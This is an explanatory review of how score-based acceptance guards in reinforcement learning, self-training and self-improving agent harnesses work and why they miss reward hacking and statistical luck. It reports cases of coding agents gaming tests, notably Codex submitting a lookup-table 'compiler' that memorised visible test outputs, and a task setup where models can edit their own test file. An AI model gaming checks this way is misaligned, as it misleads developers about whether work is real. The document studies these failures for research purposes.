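# Guards on a single score in reinforcement learning and self-training, and why they miss reward hacking

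## Background: rewards, proxies and systems that train on their own output

Developers increasingly improve AI systems through automated loops, in which software repeatedly changes a system and measures the result with little human review. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. In self-training, a language model learns from its own outputs. In a newer family of methods, the model stays the same and an agent rewrites the software around it. Any of these loops can make a system worse, so many designers add a guard, which is a rule that accepts or rejects each update based on one or more scores. The simplest guards reject an update if it lowers one chosen performance score. How well this protects the system depends on what the score measures and how the loop uses it.

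### Policies, returns and proxies

A reinforcement learning system chooses its actions according to a policy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets out the standard definitions. A policy, written π, assigns a probability to each available action in each state of the environment. Following it produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states, actions and rewards, where each reward is a number attached to one step. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted: G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1. The return varies from run to run because both the policy and the environment can involve chance. Training therefore searches for a policy with a high average return, called the expected return and written J(π) = E[G].

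In the simpler setup often used for language models, the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and a single reward arrives at the end. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives the usual objective, which is to find the model weights that maximise the average reward over prompts and the model's responses to them. A program can compute that reward, for instance by running unit tests, which are small checks that code produces the right output. If the reward is 1 for passing all the tests and 0 otherwise, a model that passes them all on 70% of its attempts has an average reward, J, of 0.7.

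Suppose a developer wants a database program and rewards a coding model for passing tests that the model can see. The true objective, meaning what the developer wants, is a database that works for its users. Nobody can measure that fully, because users will run queries that nobody thought to test. The share of visible tests passed is a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the true objective.

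*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 programming tasks built around this distinction. In its database task, the visible tests check commands such as SELECT, JOIN and GROUP BY one at a time, while the hidden tests combine them in a single query. The specification requires these combinations to work, so a program that meets it should pass both sets of tests. Coding agents often wrote separate code for each command, with no shared record of which columns a query had created. One such database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones.

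Developers have little choice but to train on proxies. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) explains that in training on human preferences, developers cannot access the true reward directly, so they maximise a substitute in the hope that the true reward rises with it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) extends this point to all the main sources of reward. A reward model that predicts human ratings reduces many considerations to one number. An AI judge has its own blind spots and biases. An automatic checker typically checks the final answer but not how the model reached it.

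Automatic checkers seem to be the most likely exception. *Soft-SVeRL* describes their rewards as reliable and not directly manipulable by the policy, which is true only while the model cannot access the checker. Coding agents often can access it, since the tests may be in the same folder as the code.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking, also called proxy exploitation, means raising a proxy in ways that do not serve the true objective. Skalse and colleagues illustrate it with a cleaning robot. The owner values each of three clean rooms at one point, but the robot earns reward only for cleaning the attic. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, the proxy rises from 0 to 1 while the true value falls from 2 to 1.

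Leaving something out of a reward does not always create this problem. If the robot earns reward for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true value. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if any policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true value, whether or not training ever finds those policies. They prove that unhackable proxies are very rare when all policies are allowed.

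A more elaborate case comes from the compiler task in *SpecBench*. A C compiler translates C programs into machine instructions. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a "compiler" that recognised each test program and looked up its answer. This submission passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the table because it compared only the visible scores.

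Researchers measure reward hacking in different ways. Zhao and colleagues subtract the pass rate on hidden tests from the pass rate on visible tests and treat the gap as the amount of hacking. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where answers can be checked exactly. The model must write an arithmetic expression that uses each given number once and equals a target, but it can also edit the file that contains the test. A separate check, which training never uses, determines whether the expression is correct. A response counts as reward hacking if it passes the test with a wrong expression.

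The gap in *SpecBench* is weaker evidence, because a model that tries to combine features and fails will also show one. For ordinary coding benchmarks with hidden tests, Khalifa and colleagues used a second model to look for signs such as test values copied into the code. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare, and they describe the fragmented database as a result of optimising one feature at a time. However, the definition above covers any change that raises the visible score without improving real use, whether or not it is deliberate.

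### Loops that change the model and loops that change its surroundings

One kind of loop changes a model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, the reward function scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

Self-training means training a model on its own outputs, selected or scored by the model itself or by an automatic checker. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) summarizes it as sampling candidate solutions, keeping the good ones and training on them. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several ways to choose the good solutions. STaR, a method from 2022, keeps solutions whose final answer is correct. Other methods keep the answer most samples agree on, or ask the model to judge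 its own work.

The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) sets two requirements for a self-improving model. The improvement loop must run without ongoing human annotation, and each round must build on the results of earlier ones. The loop may use outside components, such as checkers and teacher models, as long as they run automatically. Building on earlier rounds is attractive because gains can accumulate, but mistakes accumulate the same way. A solution with faulty reasoning but a correct answer passes a filter that checks only answers, then becomes training material for the next round. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* calls the resulting build-up of errors "drift".

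The other kind of loop leaves the model's weights unchanged and rewrites the harness, meaning the prompts, rules, tools and code around the model. According to *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), this code determines what task information the model receives at every step, which tools it can use, which parts of a long conversation are kept, and when the work is done. Expected return carries over with little change. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) writes the goal as maximising J(M, H), the expected task score of model M in harness H, by revising H while M stays fixed.

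*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets a model revise its own harness this way. The model attempts a set of tasks, and the system groups its failures by cause. The model then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one recurring failure, and the system tests every edit before adopting it. For MiniMax M2.5, one successful edit was an instruction to create a first version of the required output file as early as possible. Another interrupted the agent after 50 tool messages and told it to stop repeating itself. With these two edits and a third, the model's pass rate on a set of command-line tasks rose from 42.2% to 53.9%.

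### Propose, score, keep or discard

Systems that edit their own prompts, tools or code share a step that Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, state in general form:

1. Propose a change to the current system.
2. Score the changed system on a finite set of tasks.
3. Keep the change if the score is better than that of the version it would replace, and otherwise discard it.

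The loop then restarts from whichever version survived. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, add a diagnosis of failures before the proposal and a deployment stage after the decision, but keep the same core steps.

Loops that change weights fit this pattern less closely. Plain reinforcement learning applies each update without first testing whether the updated model performs better overall. Selection occurs when engineers compare checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training) or add a guard that can undo an update. Self-training can involve selection at two levels. A filter selects which outputs become training data, and a further comparison may determine whether the retrained model is kept. A strict output filter alone does not guarantee that retraining improves the model.

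The decision to keep or discard a proposal matters because many proposals are bad. Hu and Tang had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions and scored every candidate on 600 separate items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites, depending on the setting, improved on the version they would have replaced.

### Why a score used for selection stops being independent

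Machine learning researchers have long kept the data they use to choose a system separate from the data they use to measure its performance. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) describes three sets of data. A system learns from the training set. Researchers use the validation set to compare candidate systems and choose one. The test set, or held-out set, contains tasks used only to measure performance.

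The third set is necessary because choosing the best score also selects for luck. Seldin compares the problem to picking an archer for a competition on the basis of one trial shot each. If enough poor archers try out, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by accident. Suppose that four versions of a system each solve half of all tasks in the long run, and that each is tested on its own random set of 16 tasks. Each score on its own is a fair estimate of that 50% rate, though typically off by about 12 points in either direction, but the highest of the four scores will average about 63%.

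Errors of this size occur in real loops. In a preregistered study by Hu and Tang, the final score on the selection tasks exceeded accuracy on held-out tasks by 13 to 20 points when the loop selected on 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it selected on 256. The selection score can also rise while the held-out score falls. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps on Locally Served Reasoning* (2026) reports a run in which an optimiser accepted one of 20 edits on a question-answering task. The selection score rose from 0.620 to 0.776, while the held-out score fell by 3.22 points on a 100-point scale.

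Data set labels are unreliable in this literature, so how a set is used matters more than what it is called. Zhang and colleagues call one of their task sets held-out because the model proposing edits is never shown it. But the acceptance rule uses it, which makes it a validation set in the usual sense, so the rise to 53.9% reported above partly reflects selection on that set. In *SpecBench*, the agent works directly against the "validation" tests, and only the hidden suite is an independent measurement. *HarnessFlow* (2026) follows the standard convention of choosing the harness with the best validation score and then reporting its result on a separate test set. Shah and Kathrotia likewise split 60 bug-fixing tasks into 12 for development, 8 for validation and 40 for the final test.

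A held-out set protects against luck and memorisation, which is why the lookup-table compiler failed every hidden test, but it does not repair a flawed proxy. If a model has learned to overwrite its test file, as *Countdown-Code* permits, and the same file scores the held-out problems, the model will pass them as easily as the old ones. The held-out score would then accurately measure how often the model passes the tests, not how often it solves the problems.

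A proxy can agree with the true objective early in training and diverge from it later. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments in which both rose at first, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, treats this as a measurement problem common to benchmarks and training rewards. In both, scores can improve while the qualities they are meant to represent remain uncertain. A guard can keep such a score from falling through thousands of updates, but developers may still not know whether the system has kept those qualities.

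## Floors and ratchets: the rule and its guarantee

Guards on a single score differ mainly in the minimum score they require and whether that minimum can change. Here, S(x) is the score of version x of a system on a fixed set of tasks, where higher is better, and x′ is a proposed replacement for x.

- A floor accepts x′ if S(x′) ≥ f, where f is a number that the designer chooses in advance.
- A ratchet accepts x′ if S(x′) ≥ b, where b is the best score among the starting version and all versions accepted so far.
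- A ratchet with tolerance e accepts x′ if S(x′) ≥ b − e.

All three rules fit the same loop:

```
current = starting version
best = score(current)

repeat:
    candidate = propose_change(current)
    s = score(candidate)
    if s >= minimum:      # floor: f;  ratchet: best;  with tolerance: best - e
        current = candidate
        best = max(best, s)
    # otherwise discard the candidate and keep current
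```

"Non-divergence guard" is a descriptive name for rules of this kind, which papers mostly call "acceptance gates", "ratchets" or "no-regression rules". Divergence here means a falling score, not the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how differently two models spread probability over their possible outputs. Some of the older guarantees also use KL divergence.

### Why the accepted score cannot fall

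Let sₙ be the score of the version in place after n rounds, and bₙ the value of "best" at that point. Under a ratchet without tolerance, the two are equal at the start, because the starting version is the only one so far. Suppose they are still equal after n rounds. If the guard rejects the next candidate, neither number changes. If it accepts the candidate, the new score is at least bₙ, which equals sₙ, and the new score becomes the new "best". In both cases sₙ₊₁ ≥ sₙ and the two numbers are equal again. By induction, no sequence of proposals can lower the accepted score.

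The proof is short because it makes few assumptions. The proposals can come from gradient training, a language model or random edits, and S can measure anything. But the proof assumes that each version keeps the score it earned when it was accepted. If the score is noisy, a system's true average score can fall while the recorded scores rise. A ratchet also doesn't guarantee progress, since a loop that rejects every proposal satisfies the rule.

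A floor guarantees less than a ratchet. If the starting version scores at least f, every later version will too, but a system that climbs from 70 to 90 can then drop to f.

Designers add a tolerance because a strict ratchet blocks any route to a better system that passes through a slightly worse one. In a 2026 post on a self-editing system called the Red Queen Gödel Machine, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues instead rank each version by its descendants' scores, because some useful edits do not raise the benchmark score immediately.

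How far the score can fall under a tolerance e depends on which earlier score the guard compares against. If it compares against the best score so far, the current version is never more than e below that best, and so never more than e below the starting score. If it compares against the last accepted version, each round can lose another e. After n rounds the guard guarantees only that sₙ ≥ s₀ − n·e, and a sequence that drops by exactly e each round reaches that limit. With a tolerance of one point, the score can fall 50 points in 50 rounds while passing every comparison.

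Suppose a system starts with a score of 70 and five proposals score 74, 72, 70, 69 and 67. In a real loop, the proposals would depend on which version the rule kept, but using the same scores for every rule makes them easier to compare.

| Proposal's score | Floor at 68 | Ratchet | Tolerance of 2 from the best | Tolerance of 2 from the last accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | accept | accept | accept | accept |
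| 72 | accept | reject | accept | accept |
| 70 | accept | reject | reject | accept |
| 69 | accept | reject | reject | accept |
| 67 | reject | reject | reject | accept |
| Final score | 69 | 74 | 72 | 67 |

The rule in the last column accepts every version and finishes three points below the starting score. Measuring from the best score keeps the score from falling below 72, but it still leaves a version scoring 72 in use after the loop has found one scoring 74. A designer who allows a tolerance therefore has reason to save the best version separately.

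### A history of guarantees against getting worse

Reinforcement learning researchers wanted such guarantees long before language models. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) studied greedy updates, which switch the policy in every state to the action with the highest estimated value. If the estimates are off by up to u, one greedy update can lower performance by as much as 2γu/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.9, an error of 0.01 can lower performance by up to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

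In their alternative, conservative policy iteration, the new policy follows the proposed one with a small probability α and the old one the rest of the time. Before each update, the algorithm estimates the proposal's advantage, meaning how much better its actions are on average in the states the current policy visits. If the estimate is too small, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it chooses α small enough that the expected gain outweighs the possible harm from reaching unfamiliar states. Kakade and Langford prove that, with a probability the user can set, every update improves performance.

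However, the performance in that theorem is an average over starting states that the designer picks, usually a wider spread than the system will face in use. A robot might train from every room in a building but always start work at the front door. The theorem guarantees that each update improves the robot's average over all the rooms. Kakade and Langford conclude that, in general, not every update can also improve performance from the real starting point. They can only bound how far the final policy falls short from there. Even this early guarantee therefore covered a substitute for the performance they wanted to improve.

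Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result from these mixtures to stochastic policies in general. They prove that the expected return J of a new policy π′ satisfies

J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − C · D(π, π′), where C = 4γA/(1 − γ)².

Here L(π′) estimates the return of the new policy π′ as if it visited the same states as the old policy π. D is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state, and A is the largest absolute advantage of any action. M(π′) denotes the right-hand side. If the policy does not change, D is zero and M equals J(π). The policy that maximises M therefore has an M of at least J(π). Its actual return is at least M, so the return cannot fall.

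This guarantee comes from how the algorithm builds the update, with no test afterwards. The guarantee requires exact advantages, which are rarely available, and C can be very large. With γ = 0.99 and A = 1, C is 39,600, so even a tiny change in the policy carries a large penalty. The practical algorithm replaces the penalty with a cap on the average KL divergence and estimates the other quantities from samples. Schulman and colleagues say only that this version "tends to give monotonic improvement". *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later gave a limit on how far performance can fall in one capped update. The limit applies to each update separately, so the permitted falls can add up, as they can with a tolerance measured from the last accepted version.

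The gap between theorem and practice has persisted. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) reports that conservative policy iteration still lacked versions that keep its per-step guarantee when a function approximator, such as a neural network, estimates the values. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) still bases its analysis of language model agent training on the 2015 bound.

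Schulman and colleagues call J the "true objective" to distinguish the actual expected return from their estimate L, but J is still the expected return under whatever reward the designer supplied. If that reward counts visible tests passed, the theorem's guarantee applies to the expected number of visible tests passed.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, moved the protection into a test on each proposal. They had found conservative policy iteration impractical, because it needed more data than their whole gridworld experiment used before it would change the policy even once. In their method the user chooses a floor and an acceptable error probability δ, and the algorithm then works from recorded trajectories:

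1. It uses a fifth of the trajectories to choose one candidate policy.
2. It uses the rest to estimate the candidate's return, giving more weight to trajectories that the candidate would have been likely to produce. From these it computes a lower confidence bound.
3. It returns the candidate if the bound reaches the floor, and otherwise reports that it found no solution.

If the environment does not change, the procedure has at most a probability δ of returning a policy whose expected return is below the floor. In Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, the most cautious form of the test could approve an improvement after 900 trajectories. Other forms needed less data but relied on approximations. The repeated version of the procedure had an error rate below 0.6% on this task, well within the allowed 5%.

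Thomas and colleagues fixed the floor at the estimated performance of the initial policy. They note that a user could instead raise it to match the best policy found so far, which would make it a ratchet, or reset it to the latest policy. The probability guarantee applies to each round separately. The original paper bounded the chance of at least one bad acceptance over k rounds at 2δ, but *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the bound to kδ. With δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds and so guarantees nothing, although the real error rate may be much lower.

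AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself, replaced its current best network with a newly trained one only if the new network won 55% of the games between them. The winner then generated the next batch of training games. This differs from a ratchet on a fixed score because the opponent keeps changing. A network can beat its predecessor and still lose to an older one, so the induction proof does not apply.

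*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which dropped the comparison. It updates a single network continually and always generates games with the latest version, yet it still reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go. Training can evidently be stable without a guard, at least in games, where the rules supply an exact reward.

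### Ratchets in current systems

*CoTrace* (2026) describes a loop that trains a command-line agent by alternately revising its harness and its model weights. The loop tests each candidate on the same 102 tasks and compares the results task by task with the current version's. It adopts the candidate if more tasks are newly solved than newly broken. It adopts a tied candidate only if the test run finished without infrastructure faults. The loop changes one component at a time, testing a new harness with the old weights and then new weights with the adopted harness, so that each gain can be attributed to one component.

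Newly solved tasks minus newly broken tasks equals the change in the total, so this rule is a ratchet on the number of tasks solved. A candidate passes if it solves five new tasks and breaks four old ones. In the strongest run, a 9-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning went from solving 78 tasks to solving 90. The next candidate solved 85, so the loop rejected it. Smaller differences are harder to interpret, because repeated tests of the same system vary by about two tasks.

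*RSIV-Harness* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a ratchet with a tolerance. The system rewrites the harness of an agent that finds data and draws charts, and the guarded score is the share of 48 validation tasks that the agent completes correctly. A candidate must score no more than a chosen percentage below the best version so far, the "champion". If the champion scores 60% and the tolerance is 5%, the minimum is 57%. The candidate must also pass a second check that limits how many earlier successes it loses. If every attempt in a round fails, the system goes back to the champion.

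Lu and colleagues prove that the champion's score never falls and that the version in use never scores below the champion by more than the tolerance. Because they measure losses from the champion's score, small losses cannot accumulate. The procedure returns the champion at the end, even if the version in use scores lower. Their experiments ran only one round of improvement, so only the proof supports the guarantee over many rounds.

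*Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies a ratchet to the evaluator instead of the agent. The system writes a set of checks for each office task. For a weekly report, one check might recalculate the completion rate from the source spreadsheet. The system then invents test cases, including correct outputs, faulty outputs and near misses, and separate language models label each case with the verdict the checks should give. When a check doesn't match its label, the system proposes a repair. It accepts the repair only if the checks still match every label they matched before, match at least one they had just missed, and leave no case undecided.

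Let G be the set of cases on which the checks agree with the labels. Under Feng and colleagues' ratchet proposition, G never loses a case and gains at least one with every accepted repair. This is stricter than the rule in *CoTrace*, since no number of new successes can make up for losing an old one. It also limits the number of accepted repairs, because each one adds at least one case that was outside G at the start.

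Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the rule preserves agreement with a wrong label as firmly as agreement with a correct one. Suppose a report gives a completion rate of 92%, the source data give 78%, and the labelling model marks the report as correct. If the check also passes the report, the case enters G. The rule would then reject any later repair that made the check catch the mistake, because the repair would break an existing agreement. Feng and colleagues did not measure how often the labels were right.

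The proposition also doesn't cover cases the system never generated. The rate of agreement can fall even while G grows. If the checks match 8 of 10 labels, a new round of testing adds five cases they fail, and a repair fixes one of those five, the checks then match 9 of 15 labels, so agreement drops from 80% to 60%.

Iacob and colleagues also guard their evaluators, using a fixed set of examples with known answers. A new evaluator replaces the current one only if a cautious estimate of its accuracy on those examples is higher. They acknowledge that this ties the evaluation to what the examples can measure.

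### Failures that a guard does stop

A guard on one score takes few resources and catches serious problems. If an edit to a harness adds a bug that crashes the agent on every task, the score drops to zero and any sensible minimum rejects the edit. The same applies when self-training makes a model repeat itself or produce nonsense, as long as the model then solves fewer tasks. A model that forgets old skills while learning new ones fails a ratchet if it loses more guarded tasks than it gains.

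Many proposals in *CoTrace* were bad, as in Hu and Tang's experiments. Of 17 harness candidates that had already won a competition on a separate set of tasks, only nine improved the score on the 102 guarded tasks. In one run, the loop trained the model on successful attempts collected under many harnesses, including some that it later rejected. All three resulting models scored below the version they would have replaced. Without the guard, the loop would have continued from those weaker models.

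Lu and colleagues tested the effect of the acceptance and recovery rules by running their improvement round again without them. The resulting agent did worse on all six measures, and the share of its chart programs that ran successfully fell from 93.0% to 83.3%. This suggests that the rules helped, but the comparison covers only one round in each condition. The experiment also removed the score minimum together with the other rules, so it does not measure how much of the difference came from the ratchet.

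A guard catches forgetting only when its tasks use the lost skill in the conditions where the loss occurs. In *CoTrace*, supervised training raised the agent's score on the guarded tasks from 78 to 88 but hurt it on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems that the loop didn't use. In a standard third-party harness, the original model solved 34.7% of these problems and the supervised version solved 24.7%. Much of this loss came from the unfamiliar harness, since the supervised version solved 35.0% in the harness that the loop had built for it. That was still slightly below the 37.3% that the original model solved in its own adopted harness. The version trained with reinforcement learning beat the original model in both settings.

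## Errors in reading the score: noise, reuse and averages

A guard can let a system get worse even when the guarded score measures exactly what the developer wants. A small set of tasks gives only a rough estimate of how often the system succeeds. An average can rise while particular skills disappear, and a score taken right after an update doesn't show what the next update will do. More measurement exposes these errors, but it may not expose reward hacking. If an update passed by luck, scoring the updated system the same way on thousands of new tasks will show no gain.

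### Why keeping the better score selects for luck

Choosing the best of several scores favours lucky ones. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this bias in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It grows slowly with the number of options. In a test in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), reporting the winner's score on the same data used to pick it overstated performance by 1.5 points with three candidates and 4.0 points with 50.

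A guard adds another filter, because it keeps only candidates that appear to beat the current version. In Hu and Tang's calculation, a change that makes the system worse by one standard deviation of the measurement noise still looks better about 16% of the time. When it does, noise has raised its score by 1.53 standard deviations on average, so the log records a gain of about half a standard deviation even though the system got worse by one.

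Shawn (2026), in *PACE*, describes the usual rule, "keep it if the score went up", as a long series of uncorrected statistical tests. A researcher who tests hundreds of hypotheses on one data set and keeps every apparent success will collect many false findings. A self-improving agent that follows this rule will likewise accept many changes that bring no true improvement, which Shawn calls false commits.

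Suppose a rewrite of an agent's instructions changes the outcome on ten tasks, and each change is equally likely to be for better or worse. The rewrite has no real effect, but it wins more tasks than it loses 38% of the time. A ratchet that also accepts ties would accept it 62% of the time. If the noise in each comparison were independent, about seven or eight of 20 such rewrites would pass even a ratchet that rejects ties.

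Shawn finds that none of the standard remedies fits an automated loop well. Adding tasks reduces noise only with the square root of their number, while the number of comparisons keeps growing. Dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests requires knowing that number in advance. Using fresh tasks in every round would solve the problem, but few developers have an unlimited supply.

### A test based on betting

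PACE, Shawn's alternative, treats each proposal as a bet:

1. Run the current version and the candidate on the same tasks, one task at a time. Ignore any task that both solve or both fail.
2. Start with an imaginary stake of 1. Multiply it by 1.5 whenever only the candidate succeeds, and by 0.5 whenever only the current version succeeds.
3. Accept the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20. Reject it if the tasks run out first.

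If the candidate is no better, each task that counts is at best a fair coin toss. The stake then doesn't grow on average, because the mean of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1. By Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability, such a stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. That bounds the probability of a false commit for each candidate, even though the loop checks the stake after every task and can stop at any point. Without a loss, the candidate needs eight wins, which bring the stake to 25.6, since seven bring it only to 17.1. With one early loss, it needs ten wins.

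Shawn tested the PACE rule on small Qwen models that revised their own instructions. The loop judged each revision on the same 40 problems, and Shawn measured the true effect on 120 separate ones. In one experiment, Shawn planted a harmful instruction whose removal would bring a large gain. The usual rule made 3 to 3.4 changes per run, of which 30% to 42% were false commits, while PACE made only the one useful change. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules gained 57 points. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points and the usual rule 54, but the usual rule's result varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance.

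In another experiment, no large gain was available and the models sampled their answers at random. The usual rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were false commits, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted less than one change per run and left accuracy about where it started. A simpler paired test with a fixed number of tasks did about as well in both experiments, so most of the benefit came from requiring real evidence rather than from PACE's use of betting.

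Cautious rules also miss some real improvements. When Shawn planted a milder instruction, the usual rule recovered the full 18 points and PACE recovered 14. Hu and Tang's preregistered study found a larger loss on a question-classification task, where a paired test at the 5% level gave up 7.4 points of improvement with one model and 12.3 with another. Two other cautious rules also failed to beat the usual rule over whole runs. One discounted gains using a pilot run, and the other chose on half the tasks and confirmed on the other half.

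Shawn's loops mostly offered either one large gain or none, which favours a strict rule, whereas Hu and Tang's loops offered real gains that 16 or 64 tasks often could not confirm. Their loops also reused tasks, which creates an effect that Hu and Tang call lock-in. If the current version owes part of its score to luck on those tasks, a candidate without the same luck needs a larger real gain to replace it. This makes a ratchet stricter over time, though it may also protect a version that was selected by luck. With 16 tasks, the scores overstated the gain from changes accepted over an already selected version by 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 in a model that assumed fresh tasks. This difference is consistent with lock-in but doesn't prove it.

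*ScienceClaw* (2026) takes a simpler precaution: it requires a minimum number of improved tasks and limits the number that get worse. Suppose a change has no real effect, but each of two tasks has a 10% chance of improving by luck and a 10% chance of getting worse. A rule that accepts any net gain would accept this change 17% of the time. Requiring both tasks to improve cuts this to 1%, but it also rejects real gains that show up on only one task.

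Developers can also correct the reported gain without changing the acceptance rule. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest versions on 64 tasks that the loop had never used for selection. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, using a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget. GEPA, a widely used prompt optimiser, also overstated its gains. On question classification, it reported a gain of 38.8 points when it selected on 16 tasks, but the real gain was 19.2. On school mathematics, it reported a gain of 6.2 points for a program that was 0.9 points worse.

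*Phantom Gains* (2026) adds a control for loops that train model weights. It scores an untrained copy of the starting model in exactly the same way, which shows how much apparent change comes from the evaluation alone. That baseline is also an estimate, so measuring it only once repeats the mistake of relying on a single measurement.

### Guarantees for a whole run

PACE limits the error for each candidate separately, so a run that tests 100 useless candidates could still accept up to five of them on average. Its proof also assumes that each candidate was designed without using the tasks used to test it. In a real loop, the proposer often sees its earlier results on those tasks. It might write instructions that suit the questions it failed, and retesting on the same questions would then overstate the gain.

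*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a procedure called REUSE. The proposer may use separate development data, but it is told only which candidates the guard accepted on the evaluation tasks. Information about those tasks can therefore reach the proposer only through the sequence of decisions, and the number of possible sequences is finite. Before round t, with p earlier acceptances and K candidates per round, there are C(t − 1, p) · Kᵖ possible sequences, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p rounds that had an acceptance. Once the sequence is fixed, the candidates do not depend on the evaluation tasks, so an ordinary statistical test is valid for that sequence.

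REUSE divides a total error probability α among all the tests that any sequence could produce. Each candidate in round t receives

δ = α / [t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · Kᵖ⁺¹].

Sun and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, every change accepted during the run is a true improvement on the underlying distribution of tasks. With α = 0.05 and eight candidates per round, each candidate in the first round has an error allowance of about 0.0016. By the tenth round, after two acceptances, the allowance is about two in a billion.

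Such strict tests need many tasks. If two versions differ on 10% of tasks and the evaluation set has 2,000, then by Sun and colleagues' formula the smallest gain the procedure can reliably detect is about 2.7 points in the first round and 4.5 points in the tenth. With 10,000 tasks, the tenth-round figure falls to about 2 points. A loop with only 40 or 100 tasks would rarely accept a new version.

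Their experiment used a language model to revise a program that predicts forest types from map data. Each run had 200 rounds, with up to eight proposals per round. They measured the true effect of every accepted change on 50,000 separate examples. The table gives results from 30 runs at each size of evaluation set. The rule based on PACE uses a fixed-size test at the 5% level instead of Shawn's betting procedure.

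| Rule | Evaluation examples | Changes accepted per run | False acceptances in 30 runs | True gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the candidates | 2,000 | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Based on PACE | 2,000 | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Equal error allowance for every test | 2,000 | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 2,000 | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |
| Best of the candidates | 10,000 | 14.2 | 71 | 7.19 |
| Based on PACE | 10,000 | 8.1 | 3 | 7.23 |
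| Equal error allowance for every test | 10,000 | 6.5 | 0 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 10,000 | 5.9 | 0 | 7.19 |

REUSE accepted no false improvements and gained about as much as the least cautious rule. But the equal split accepted none either, although it doesn't account for how later proposals depend on earlier results. The experiment therefore doesn't show that counting the possible histories prevented any errors. REUSE gained more than the equal split with 2,000 examples, probably because it uses its error allowance early, when large improvements are still available, while the equal split allows each test only 0.00003 from the start.

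In this task, the false acceptances also did little lasting damage, since the best-of-candidates rule ended with the same true gain. The main benefit of the guarantee was a trustworthy record of which changes had helped.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, use a weaker guarantee to allow more progress. Their method, TRUST, limits the false evolution rate, which is the expected share of accepted updates that make the system worse by at least a chosen margin ε. If F of R accepted updates are that harmful, the rate is the average of F/R, with F/R counted as zero when the loop accepts nothing.

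TRUST starts with an error budget q and collects evidence by betting, as PACE does. Each test uses part of the budget, and the amount deducted for a given error level shrinks as the loop accepts more updates. A language model reads the history and allocates more of the budget to candidates that look promising. The guarantee holds even when the model makes mistakes, though these can waste some of the budget.

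The proof of the guarantee assumes that reusing tasks inflates scores by no more than β, a correction the user sets. Gao and colleagues used a β of 0.01 in their experiments, which on their scale allows an average error of two points in the measured difference between two versions. They offer no way to find the right value from data. Hu and Tang's loops worked differently, but their final selection scores were 1 to 5 points too high even with 256 tasks.

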